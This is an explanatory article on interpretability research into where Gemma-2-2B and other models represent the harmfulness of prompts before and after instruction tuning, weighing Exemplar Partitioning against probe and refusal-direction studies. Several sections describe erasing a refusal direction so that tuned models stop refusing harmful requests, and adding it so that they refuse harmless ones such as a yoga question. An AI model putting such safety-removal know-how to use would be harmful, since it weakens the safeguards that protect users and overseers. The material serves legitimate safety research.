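# How instruction tuning can move a harmfulness distinction from earlier prompt tokens to the final token

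## Tokens, activations and the point where a reply is chosen

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Developers usually build a chat assistant in two stages. First they train a network only to predict what comes next in a vast quantity of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues documents but has not yet been trained to answer requests. Then they train it further on instructions and good replies, and usually on human preferences and on declining dangerous requests. This second stage, including any safety training, is instruction tuning, and it produces a tuned model.

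A tuned model normally declines to explain how to make a bomb, so its internal state must differ between that request and a harmless one by the time it produces its first words. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside such models, want to know where that difference is and whether tuning creates it or uses something the base model already had. *An Introduction to Exemplar Partitioning*, a May 2026 post by Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Laboratories, proposes an answer based on comparing Google's small model Gemma-2-2B before and after tuning. According to Rumbelow, the base model represents harmful content while it processes a prompt, but this representation reaches the last position, where the reply begins, only after tuning.

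### Two requests, token by token

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and a few special markers. Chat models also use a chat template, a fixed format around the user's request that marks whose turn it is. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes the template for the first three generations of Gemma. Here are the requests "Tell me how to make a cake." and "Tell me how to make a bomb." in that template, assuming that each short word is a single token.

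| Position | Token | Part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker for the beginning of the text | template |
| 2 | marker that opens a turn | template |
| 3 | the word "user" | template |
| 4 | line break | template |
| 5–10 | "Tell", "me", "how", "to", "make", "a" | request |
| 11 | "cake" or "bomb" | request |
| 12 | full stop | request (instruction-end token) |
| 13 | marker that closes a turn | template |
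| 14 | line break | template |
| 15 | marker that opens a turn | template |
| 16 | the word "model" | template |
| 17 | line break | template (final token) |

The fixed pieces are called template tokens. The instruction-end token is the last token of the user's request, here the full stop. The final token is the last token of the whole prompt, and a within-prompt position is any position before it. Other developers use different markers, and Google changed its own in the next generation, as *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* explains.

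The two prompts differ only in the token at position 11, so any difference in what the model does at position 17 must come from that token, six positions earlier.

### How information travels

For each token the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. In Gemma-2-2B it has 2,304 numbers, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). The running vector at one position, from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream, so named because each layer adds to it and leaves the rest in place. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

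$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$. At the first layer it is the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token. The MLP term is a small network that takes in one position's vector and changes only that position. Attention, the only term that takes in other positions, mixes information from positions 1 to $i$ and adds the result at position $i$, so information can move only to later positions.

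Positions 1 to 10 therefore have identical activations in the cake and bomb prompts, in every layer. At position 11 the embeddings differ. Position 12 is the same full stop in both prompts, with the same embedding, so any difference there or at the template tokens after it must come from attention. The difference can reach position 17 directly, if an attention head (one of several units that perform attention in parallel) uses position 11, or indirectly, through the full stop or the template. Attention in each layer uses the activations that earlier positions have at the start of that layer, so if position 11 first represents the request's danger in layer 15, that representation cannot affect position 17 in layer 10.

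After the last layer $L$, the model converts each position's activation into one score per vocabulary item, and the scores into probabilities:

$$y_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Unembed}(x_i^{(L+1)})\big)$$

The probabilities $y_i$ predict token $i+1$. At positions 1 to 16, the prediction goes unused because the next token is already in the prompt. Position 17 is the last in the prompt, so the model selects the reply's first token from $y_{17}$, appends it as position 18, and repeats the process from there. Whether the reply opens with "Sorry" or "To" therefore depends on the final token's activation. The rest of the prompt affects that choice only through what attention has already added to this activation.

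The final prompt token does not settle the entire reply, because the model can draw on the prompt again when it produces later words. But tuning shows most at the start of the reply. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied the same Gemma-2-2B pair in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. When they put the base model's activations into the tuned model, the error in its predictions was more than three times as large near the start of the reply as across the whole reply.

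A model doesn't have to use information at the position where it holds it. The next token after both "cake" and "bomb" is a full stop, so the danger of bombs doesn't help predict it. The model may well still represent that danger at position 11, because training also strengthens information that later positions can use to make better predictions. But the information won't affect position 17 if attention there doesn't fetch it or fetches too little to matter. A base model's attention fetches what helped predict ordinary text, which doesn't necessarily include harmfulness at the end of a chat prompt.

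### What tuning changes

Tuning adjusts the network's weights without adding new parts, which changes what information attention retrieves and how the model uses it. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods: supervised training on example replies, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. All of them score the reply rather than the prompt, so one would expect much of their effect to appear at the positions just before the reply.

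Minder and colleagues found something like this. They trained a crosscoder, a tool that learns one dictionary of features for two models at once, on layer 13 of the base and tuned Gemma models. Of the features that belonged almost wholly to the tuned model, 40% fired mainly on template tokens. They then ran the tuned model's upper layers on the base model's activations, substituting the tuned model's own activations only at template tokens. This closed roughly half of the gap between the two models over the first words of the reply. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground* (2025) makes a related argument about safety, that tuned models' decisions rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region. But the crosscoder cannot settle the dispute here because, as Minder and colleagues point out, it cannot distinguish a feature that tuning created from an old one that now fires in new places.

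The template complicates any comparison with a base model because developers reserve its markers for tuning. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on the generation after Gemma 2, describes one tokenizer for base and tuned models, with some control tokens dedicated to the instruction format. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) surveyed a wide range of models and found that many have untrained special tokens, often deliberately, so that developers can fine-tune later without changing the tokenizer. Some tokens expected to be untrained had nevertheless appeared in training data, probably through code repositories and guides to language models. Land and Bartolo tested the first Gemma generation but not the second, so it is reasonable to presume, though they did not measure it, that the Gemma-2-2B base model has had little or no training on its turn markers.

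The models' behaviour also supports this. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024) reports that the larger Gemma 2 9B base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given the Gemma template. The experimenters then switched to a slightly altered format, with "assistant" in place of "model" and colons after the speakers' names. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B base model had no difficulty with its own template, and several commenters suspected that its developers had mixed instruction data into the original training. Base models clearly differ a good deal in how familiar they are with chat templates.

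Rumbelow used the same chat format for base and tuned models, both in the May post and in the third version of the full paper, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). If the base model's final token shows no trace of harmfulness, there are at least two possible reasons. The model may hold the information at earlier tokens and not bring it forward, or it may not treat the final position as the start of an assistant's reply. The final token is a line break, which is very familiar to a base model, but the markers around it are unfamiliar.

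### Harmfulness, the refusal signal and refusing

"The model knows that this is harmful" can mean that the model represents the request's content as harmful, that it represents that it is going to refuse, or that it refuses, which is observable behaviour. A tuned model does all three for the bomb request and none for the cake request, so an experiment that only contrasts such requests cannot show which of the three it has detected.

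A tuned model sometimes answers a harmful request or declines a harmless one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses such mistakes to argue that harmfulness and refusal are distinct signals at distinct tokens. A base model could in principle learn to represent harm well from the crime reports and chemistry warnings in its training text, yet have no tendency to refuse anything.

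Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This count does not show whether the reply made sense or contained harmful material anyway, so they also ran a separate safety classifier. In the discussion under the online post of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers acknowledged that the refusal signal they found may be a fairly shallow push towards refusal words. They left open whether models also have a concept of declining to answer.

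### Reading a distinction out of activations

The simplest tool is a difference in means. Researchers average the activations at one layer and position over a set of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \nu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Any two sets of prompts have somewhat different average activations, perhaps only because one set has longer sentences, so the difference vector alone is weak evidence. Arditi and colleagues strengthened the evidence by intervening on the model's activations. They computed a vector for every layer and every template token after the request, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and kept the vector $r$ with the best effect on behaviour. They then erased its direction by replacing each activation $x$ with $x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Refusals fell sharply in 13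 tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. The vector is called the refusal direction because of these effects, although the prompts used to compute it differ in harmfulness. Because the erasure covered every layer and position at once, it does not show which position the model depended on. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction comes from the same subtraction at the instruction-end token.

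A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, sums the results, and outputs "harmful" if the total is above a threshold and "harmless" if it is below. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test them on held-out prompts. A high score means that a simple rule can recover the label from the activation at that position, but the model may not use that information, and the rule may detect little more than vocabulary. The third version of Rumbelow's paper quotes scores from AxBench, a benchmark that tests how well a method detects 500 assorted concepts in short texts, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Probes on the tuned Gemma-2-2B and differences in means both reached 0.946, while a classifier that used only the words in each text reached 0.931. Harmful prompts also contain telltale words, so a harmfulness probe needs to be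 compared with a words-only classifier. In the comments on the May post, Rumbelow also worried that a probe trained on the kinds of harm its designer thought of can score well and still miss a kind that the model represents differently.

In clustering, the researcher groups activations by how close they lie to one another, without using labels, and then checks whether the groups match harmful and harmless prompts. Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning works this way. A match means that the distinction is among the larger differences at that position, but it doesn't show what the distinction is. Zhao and colleagues, for example, ask in their slides whether clusters at the final token reflect harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. A failure to match is much weaker evidence, because clustering can miss a small distinction that is present. If two activations differ by 10 units along directions related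 to topic and by 1 unit along a direction related to harm, harm contributes only 1 part in 101 to the squared distance between them. Clustering will then sort by topic, although a probe could still find the harm direction easily.

Rumbelow argues that the base model already represents harm at earlier tokens and that tuning moves this same representation to the final token, where the tuned model distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts. The results in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* suggest instead that, where the reply begins, base models already make this distinction and have some tendency to act on it, and that tuning strengthens it. If Zhao and colleagues are right, harmfulness at the instruction-end token and refusal at the final token are separate signals, so what appears at the final token after tuning may not be the earlier representation.

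## Dividing activations into regions and comparing two models

Rumbelow's claim about Gemma is based on Exemplar Partitioning (EP), which clusters activations into regions by direction. In the base model, harmful and harmless prompts fell into the same region at the final token, which Rumbelow reports as the model not separating them. That may be a fact about the model, but the result also depends on how large the regions are, which activations were used to start them and which tokens went into the partition.

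### Building a partition

EP adapts the leader algorithm, which John Hartigan described in 1975. The algorithm goes through a dataset once. Each item joins an existing group if it is close enough to that group's first member, the leader, and otherwise becomes the leader of a new group. *Clustering the Nearest Neighbor Gaussian Process* (2025), a statistics paper, suggests the algorithm for very large datasets because it scales easily and keeps every item within a chosen radius of its leader. Rumbelow applies the algorithm to the activations at one layer of a model, as follows.

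1. Run some sample text through the model and average the activations. This average is the centre, $\mu$.
2. Subtract the centre from each activation $a$ and divide by the length of the result, so that activations differ only in direction:

$$\phi(a) = \frac{a-\mu}{\lVert a-\mu\rVert}$$

3. Measure the cosine distance between pairs of sampled activations, $d(a,b) = 1-\phi(a)\cdot\phi(b)$. It is 0 for identical directions, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones. Set the threshold $\theta_p$ at the $p$-th percentile of these distances. With $p=10$, a tenth of the sampled pairs lie closer together than the threshold.
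4. Go through the activations in turn. If the nearest exemplar lies within the threshold, the activation joins its region. If not, the activation founds a new region and becomes its exemplar.
5. Stop when a whole batch of activations adds no new region.

A fixed exemplar represents each region. Rumbelow points out that a running average of the region's members would drift as members arrive. This usually produces a few giant regions near the overall mean that absorb nearly everything. An average may also be a vector that the model never produces, whereas an exemplar is always a real activation. *Similarity networks for classification* (2014) recommends leaders for the same reason.

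Each region does keep an average for later use. The region mean is the average direction of its members, scaled to length one. The region's coherence records how well the members agree:

$$c_i = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_{a \in C_i}\phi(a) \big\rVert}{|C_i|}$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of members of region $i$. Coherence is 1 if the members all point the same way and falls as they spread out. An activation counts towards the region it joins on arrival, even if a later exemplar is closer. Once the partition is complete, the researcher assigns each activation to the region with the nearest exemplar, however far away that is. A region's mean can therefore include activations that this lookup would place in another region.

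The percentile $p$ controls how fine the partition is. For layer 12 of the base Gemma-2-2B, the earlier version of Rumbelow's paper, which contains the original base-versus-tuned experiment, reports 20,295 regions at $p=1$ and 203 at $p=10$. The data came from the Pile, a large public collection of text. At $p=10$ the threshold was a cosine distance of 0.874, an angle of about 83 degrees. That angle indicates some similarity, because two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly always within 3 degrees of perpendicular. The requirement is still loose, and two members of a region can differ from each other more than either differs from the exemplar.

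Rumbelow states thresholds as percentiles so that $p=10$ has the same meaning in every layer and model. In a Hugging Face collection of EP partitions for many layers of the larger model Qwen3.6-27B, a distance of 0.80 is the 28th percentile in layer 0 and the 2nd in layer 31. A given percentile always refers to the same share of pairs, but the level of detail can differ. At about the 10th percentile, one partition in layer 14 has 11,664 regions and one in layer 44 has 352.

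The same thing happened in the original comparison of the two Gemma models. At $p=12$ the threshold was 0.838 for the base model and 0.650 for the tuned one, or about 81 and 70 degrees. Base activations could therefore be further apart than tuned activations and still share a region. In effect, Rumbelow divided the base model's activations more coarsely, which could by itself hide a distinction that the tuned model's finer partition would have shown.

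The stopping rule may also leave rare kinds of activation without a region of their own, in which case the lookup assigns them to the nearest exemplar. For the Pile partitions, the build ended after one full batch of 128 excerpts of 128 tokens, or 16,384 activations, produced no new region. If tokens were independent, a kind of activation that occurs once in 16,384 tokens would have a 37% chance of being absent from any given batch. Rumbelow did not tune this setting.

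### How the order of the data changes the regions

Suppose three activations lie at 0, 20 and 40 degrees on a circle and arrive in that order. The threshold is 30 degrees, a cosine distance of $1-\cos 30^\circ \approx 0.134$. The activation at 0 degrees starts a region and becomes its exemplar. The one at 20 degrees joins that region because its distance from the exemplar is only 0.060. The one at 40 degrees is too far from the exemplar, at 0.234, so it starts a second region.

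If the activation at 20 degrees arrives first, those at 0 and 40 degrees are both within 30 degrees of it, so there is only one region. Of the six possible orders, four produce two regions and two produce one.

Suppose the activation at 0 degrees comes from a request for a cake recipe, the one at 20 from a question about kitchen fires, and the one at 40 from a request for bomb instructions. The partition then separates the cake request from the bomb request in the first case but not in the second, even though the model and its activations are the same in both.

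*Automatic workflow for the classification of local DNA conformations*, which uses clustering to sort shapes of DNA, calls this dependence on order the leader algorithm's major drawback. The paper's method finds the neighbourhood of every data point and then keeps the largest. In the example above, the largest neighbourhood is always the one around 20 degrees, so every order produces one region. But this requires comparing every point with every other, which is impractical for a long stream of activations that the researcher wants to process once and discard.

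The order in which activations are processed has a large effect in practice. In the earlier version of the paper, Rumbelow partitioned the tuned model's activations on the same 600 prompts in four different orders at $p=12$. The region with the most refusals held between 279 and 405 prompts, depending on the order. Rumbelow then erased the direction of that region's exemplar from the model's activations and tested the model on new harmful prompts, 98% of which it normally refused. Refusals fell by 74 and 96 percentage points with two of the orders and did not fall with the other two. Someone who had tried only one order could have concluded either that this region was crucial to refusal or that it was irrelevant.

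Rumbelow offers a score for judging which regions are likely to survive a change of order:

$$D_i = \log_{10}\!\big(N_i\,c_i^2\big)$$

where $N_i$ is the number of members and $c_i$ the coherence. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 scores about 2.4, and one with 10 members and a coherence of 0.9 scores about 0.9. The reasoning is that an average over many members that agree should not change much if the build starts from a different activation.

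To test the score, Rumbelow built five partitions of the base model's layer 12 activations in different orders, at each of three percentiles, and matched regions across the partitions. A region's stability was the average cosine similarity between its mean and the means of its counterparts. The score's rank correlation with stability was about 0.68. The highest-scoring fifth of regions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest-scoring fifth.

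Most of this comes from size, since the logarithm of the member count alone has a rank correlation of 0.62 to 0.65, while coherence alone has one of 0.30 to 0.43. More importantly for the dispute about harmfulness, a region's mean can be stable while prompts move in and out of the region. In the example with three activations, the merged region has a coherence of 0.96 and scores 0.44, while the two separate regions score 0.29 and 0, so choosing by score would favour the partition that puts cake and bomb together. The score is useful for finding large, well-defined regions, but it can't replace rebuilding the partition in many orders and counting how often harmful and harmless prompts separate.

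### Regions and sparse autoencoder features

A more common tool for finding structure without labels is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a fixed list of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. A request for a dangerous chemical recipe might activate one feature for chemistry, another for instructions and another for danger. EP places the same activation in a single region, which reflects the features that contribute most to its direction, so a weak danger feature may not affect which region is chosen. Danger may also be spread over several regions, each of which combines it with a different topic. But EP needs only roughly a thousandth as many tokens as an SAE. The earlier version of Rumbelow's paper compared the 203 regions at $p=10$ with a published SAE for the same model and layer. About a fifth of the regions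 had a good match among the SAE's features, but only 39 of nearly 14,000 features had a good match among the regions. A researcher can recover some of the lost detail by recording an activation's distance to every exemplar instead of just the nearest, but reporting only that two prompts share a region leaves those distances out.

### Which tokens go into the partition

The original experiment put the activations from all token positions of its prompts into one partition per model. The third version of the paper uses only final tokens, which changes what the method can detect.

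When activations from all tokens are clustered together, the largest differences are mostly between kinds of words. The online article *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* grouped nearly 25 million activations from a tuned Qwen model on the Pile. It centred and scaled them as in EP, but clustered them with k-means, which uses averages instead of exemplars. The broadest 64 clusters included ones for verbs, nouns, adjectives, place names and biomedical terms. At a finer level, the word "in" had different clusters for its use after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence. The final tokens of chat prompts are much more alike, since each is the same line break after the same markers.

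The threshold depends on the distances between activations at all token positions, and almost all of those pairs include a token that isn't final. If every prompt had 17 tokens, like the bomb request in the Gemma template, only 1 pair of activations in 289, or about 0.35%, would consist of two final tokens. Even if final tokens were closer to one another than any other activations, the distances between them would make up only the bottom 0.35%, and a threshold at the 12th percentile would be far too wide to separate them.

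*Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) describes the same weakness of leader clustering in a different setting. In one example, 1,000 tightly packed points fall into a single group, so an analysis that keeps only one representative per group treats them like an isolated point. The partition shows that the points are close together relative to the radius, but not how they are arranged within it.

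Pooling also affects the centre. Suppose that, relative to the average over all tokens, every final-token activation has a component of 10 units in some shared direction because it is a final token. Harmful prompts also have +1 unit along a perpendicular direction, and harmless prompts have −1. The two kinds of activation are then about 11 degrees apart, a cosine distance of 0.02. If the researcher instead calculates the centre from equal numbers of harmful and harmless final tokens, subtracting it removes the shared 10 units, and the two kinds of activation point in opposite directions, a cosine distance of 2.

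Real prompts also differ in topic, length and phrasing, so their results are unlikely to be this clean. But the example shows why a distinction can be obvious in a partition built on final tokens even when it doesn't appear in a pooled one.

When EP is applied only to final tokens, it can magnify differences that are tiny compared with everything else the model represents and that have little effect on its output, because EP discards the length of each centred activation. A partition without earlier tokens also can't show whether the base model represents harm at those tokens, or whether that representation resembles the one at the tuned model's final token.

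### Matching regions between the base and tuned models

After partitioning each model's activations, the researcher has to decide which regions correspond. One option is to pair them one to one so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm is the standard way to find this pairing. Suppose that base region A has a similarity of 0.9 to tuned region X and 0.8 to Y, while base region B has 0.7 to X and 0.1 to Y. The highest total comes from pairing A with Y and B with X, even though A is most similar to X. The method assumes that each region has at most one counterpart. If tuning splits a base region into three, at least two of the pieces will be matched to other base regions or left unmatched.

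In the earlier version of the paper, Rumbelow used this method to match Pile partitions of the two Gemma models by their exemplars. The median similarity of the pairs was 0.24 in layer 12, where only 15 of 145 pairs reached 0.7, and 0.20 in layer 20, where only 5 of 176 did. Rebuilding a partition of a single model in a different order gave average similarities of 0.6 to 0.8, so Rumbelow concludes that tuning substantially reorganised the activations.

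That conclusion seems too strong. The comparison between rebuilds used region means, which average out much of the noise, whereas the comparison between models used single exemplars. The rebuilds also used finer partitions. A typical pair of matched exemplars had a similarity of 0.24, or a distance of 0.76. This is within the base model's layer 12 threshold of 0.874, so one exemplar was close enough to have joined the other's region. The proper baseline would be matched exemplars from two rebuilds of the same model at the same percentile.

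Another option is to match each region in one model to the region in the other whose mean has the most similar direction. Several regions can share a counterpart, so the method can handle regions that split or merge between models. Region means also depend less on which activation arrived first. However, the method gives every region a counterpart, even if nothing in the other model corresponds to it.

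The original experiment had 207 tuned regions and 77 base regions, and the median similarity over all possible pairs was 0.018. The May claim relies on a match between the tuned model's refusal region and a base region of harmful content at earlier tokens. This match is at the 98.9th percentile, but the best of 77 unrelated candidates would, on average, fall at about the 98.7th, so the high rank is hardly evidence of a special relationship. The region means are also averages over tokens at every position, and Rumbelow acknowledges that a strict comparison of what the models represent at the final token should use averages over final tokens alone.

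Both methods compare vectors from different models, so they assume that a direction means the same thing in each. Separately trained models need not share coordinates, but a tuned model starts from the base model's weights, which makes the assumption much more plausible. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* also provides some direct evidence that at least one direction kept some of its meaning. A vector taken from a chat model's activations could both induce and prevent refusal in the corresponding base model.

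A strong similarity between directions in the two models is good evidence that they share a direction, but a weak one could mean either that the representation is new or that it has moved. For example, if tuning rotated the harmfulness direction by 60 degrees, its similarity to the original would fall to 0.5 even if it carried the same information. Each partition also has its own centres, so if tuning moves the average activation, an activation that is identical in both models will have a different direction in each partition. Crosscoders avoid this ambiguity by learning a separate direction in each model for every shared feature.

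The third version of Rumbelow's paper matches regions between two models with a round trip through shared prompts. Both models process the same prompts, and every activation comes from a known prompt and position, so a researcher can link regions by their contents without comparing vectors. In the simplest form, the researcher takes the prompts in one model's region and finds the region of the other model that contains most of them. The researcher then takes all the prompts in that second region and checks whether most of them fall in the original region.

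Suppose that the base model has 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts in a single region, and that the tuned model puts the harmful ones in one region and divides the harmless ones into regions of 30 and 20. A trip from the base region goes to the tuned model's harmful region and back to the base region. A trip from the harmless region of 30 goes to the base region, then to the harmful region, because that region contains more of the base region's prompts. The second trip doesn't return to where it started, which shows that the tuned model splits the base region.

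The round trip assumes that the regions contain enough shared prompts for a majority to be meaningful, but it doesn't assume that the models share coordinates. It can't establish that the models represent a group of prompts in the same way. A base model might group bomb requests by their vocabulary, while a tuned model might group them because it is about to refuse them. The round trip would succeed even though the two regions reflect different things. When both partitions contain only final tokens, the round trip can only connect final-token regions with each other. Rumbelow's original proposal connects earlier tokens in the base model with the final token in the tuned model. The evidence from EP for that connection is the similarity of region means, which assumes shared coordinates.

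## The view that base models already hold the distinction where the reply begins

The rival view to Rumbelow's is that a network trained only to predict text is already in a different state by the end of a prompt if the prompt asks for something harmful, so tuning doesn't need to bring that difference forward from earlier tokens. Before tuning, the difference has little effect on what the network writes, and tuning connects it to refusal. If this view is right, a classifier should be able to detect harmfulness near the final token about as well before tuning as after it, and tuning should mainly change how the model uses that information.

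The view developed in 2024 from experiments on models that are now old. Later work has mostly confirmed that base models carry some harmfulness distinction to the end of a prompt, but has given less support to the further claim that tuning merely strengthens an existing refusal mechanism.

### The 2024 experiments

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues asked whether safety training creates the refusal direction or uses one that already exists. They took the direction from each of four tuned models (Qwen 1.8B and 14B, Gemma 7B and Llama-3 8B) and ran samples of 128 harmful and harmless instructions through each model and its base version. At each layer, they measured how similar the activations were to the direction. In both the base and tuned models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the representation exists before tuning and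 that tuning repurposes it for refusal.

They took these measurements at a line break they had added directly after the instruction. The base models received no chat template, and the tuned models received only the part that precedes the instruction. In the full Gemma template, five tokens separate the end of the instruction from the start of the reply. They therefore found the distinction one token after the instruction, closer to the instruction-end token than to where Rumbelow looked for it.

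Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained classifiers instead of measuring a single direction. They trained a linear classifier and a neural network with one layer of 100 units on each layer's activations at the last position of the prompt. They tested base and tuned models from five families (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon), with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to chance on the embeddings, before the first layer. It approached 80% after the first layer and exceeded 95% a few layers later. Results were about the same for base and tuned models.

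A distinction that appears this early probably depends heavily on vocabulary, because attention in the first layer can retrieve only the embeddings of individual tokens. The prompts also came from different sources, with the harmful ones taken from public test collections and the harmless ones written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same kinds of classifier to tell GPT-4's harmless prompts from Claude's, average accuracy across layers was around 95% in the tuned models they tried. So the last position holds a lot of information about a prompt, in base models too, but the experiment can't show how much of that information concerns harm.

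Neither experiment tested whether base models refuse, and Arditi and colleagues wrote that these models do not. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* corrected that claim later in 2024. In its tests, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for the tuned versions. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a stock refusal phrase.

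A model that refused about half of all requests, harmful or not, would produce the same 48%, so the rate for harmless requests matters too. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones.

This is the best argument for the rival view, because it doesn't depend on a classifier. A model that refuses harmful requests so much more often than harmless ones must have some information about the difference when it starts to reply. If the reply opens with "Sorry", the information was already at the final prompt token, which determines the first word. If it opens with "I cannot", the model may have used the information only one token later, because "I" can also begin a helpful answer.

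*Base LLMs Refuse Too* also tests whether base and tuned models refuse in the same way. It computes a harmful-minus-harmless direction from 32 pairs of instructions, once in each base model and once in its tuned version. With the directions added to their activations, the base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests. In Gemma and Qwen, removing the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. The paper concludes that tuning reinforced an existing mechanism in these two models.

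LLaMA 1 didn't fit this view. Its developers collected its web text before ChatGPT's release, so it had seen few if any chatbot refusals, yet it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt. Adding the base model's own direction often produced what the experimenters call incompetent refusals, in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. Removing that direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. The same direction also failed to suppress refusals in Vicuna, the tuned version, although Vicuna's own direction did.

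### Using the base model's direction in a tuned model

Most of the successful transfers in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* went from the tuned model to the base model. If tuning had only strengthened the base model's mechanism, the base model's direction should also work in the tuned model. Du and colleagues tested this in the Llama-3.1-8B family with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They removed the base model's direction to try to reduce refusals of the harmful requests, and added it to try to induce refusals of the harmless ones.

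| Model | Harmful requests refused, no intervention | With the base direction removed | Harmless requests refused, no intervention | With the base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 17% | 1% | 59% |
| Tuned on example replies only | 99% | 99% | 1% | 85% |
| Fully tuned (Instruct) | 98% | 95% | 0% | 8% |

The base direction had almost no effect in the fully tuned model. The model was easy to steer with the right vector, since its own direction reduced refusals of harmful requests to 1% and raised refusals of harmless ones to 100%. Du and colleagues report similarly limited transfer for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two models that had seemed to support simple reinforcement. In the Llama family, the base and tuned directions have little in common.

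The base direction has some connection to refusal, since it made the model tuned on example replies refuse 85% of harmless requests. The two tuned models come from separate training efforts on the same base model, so comparing them can't show whether the first stage of tuning keeps the base model's mechanism and later preference training replaces it. Even in the base model, removing the direction only reduced refusals from 21% to 17%, which suggests that those refusals mostly depend on something else.

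These results count against the idea that tuning strengthens a refusal mechanism the base model already had. They are consistent with a weaker version of the rival view, in which the base model has the distinction and tuning builds most of its connection to refusal.

### Readable before tuning, connected to refusal after it

Two papers from October 2026 support the more modest version. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in three base models as in the models tuned from them. The AUROC, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for the tuned models.

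In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 pairs of base and tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They tested whether a linear probe can read harmfulness from what each attention and MLP block adds to the residual stream, and whether that addition makes the model more inclined to refuse.

For the second question, they convert an activation $h$ directly into vocabulary scores, as though the model had no further layers. If $z_w(h)$ is the resulting score for word $w$, $\mathcal{R}$ a set of words typical of refusals and $\mathcal{C}$ a set typical of compliance, the evidence for refusal is

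$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

A block's refusal writing is the change in this quantity across the block. Some blocks might promote refusal words for every prompt, so Weng and colleagues subtract the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones. A block that adds 0.5 on average for harmful prompts and 0.1 for harmless ones has a harm-selective score of 0.4.

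The probes did not perform systematically better after tuning, and harmfulness became somewhat less readable from the MLP blocks. But the MLPs wrote more harm-selective refusal evidence after tuning in all 18 pairs. In the base models, the MLPs largely cancelled one another out. For every 10 units of refusal evidence that some layers added, others removed 7.8. After tuning, they removed only 3.2. In the median model, the last quarter of the layers contributed 23% of the added evidence before tuning and 64% after.

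Weng and colleagues also checked whether the MLPs had become more active in general. They compared writing towards refusal words with writing towards 16 matched sets of unrelated words. In base models the ratio was 1.10, so harmful prompts pushed the MLPs towards refusal words hardly more than towards unrelated ones. In tuned models the ratio was 4.20. This is close to what the rival view predicts, which is that harmfulness is readable throughout but its specific link to refusal is weak or absent until tuning.

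A weakness of the comparison is that it measured tuned models just before the answer, after the chat template, but base models at the final token of the input. If that input was the bare request, its final token is the instruction-end token, and the probes would show only that harmfulness is readable where the request ends, which Rumbelow doesn't dispute. Weng and colleagues did repeat the comparison on the same input and at the same position for six pairs, and refusal writing again increased in all of them. But that check tested the link to refusal, while the dispute with Rumbelow is over whether harmfulness is readable at that position before tuning.

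### Tuning as a gate on behaviour

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (May 2026), Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra studied what individual neurons do in eight pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the activity of every MLP neuron at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts, and selected the 0.1% whose average activity differed most between the two kinds of prompt. They then made these neurons less or more active while the model wrote its reply.

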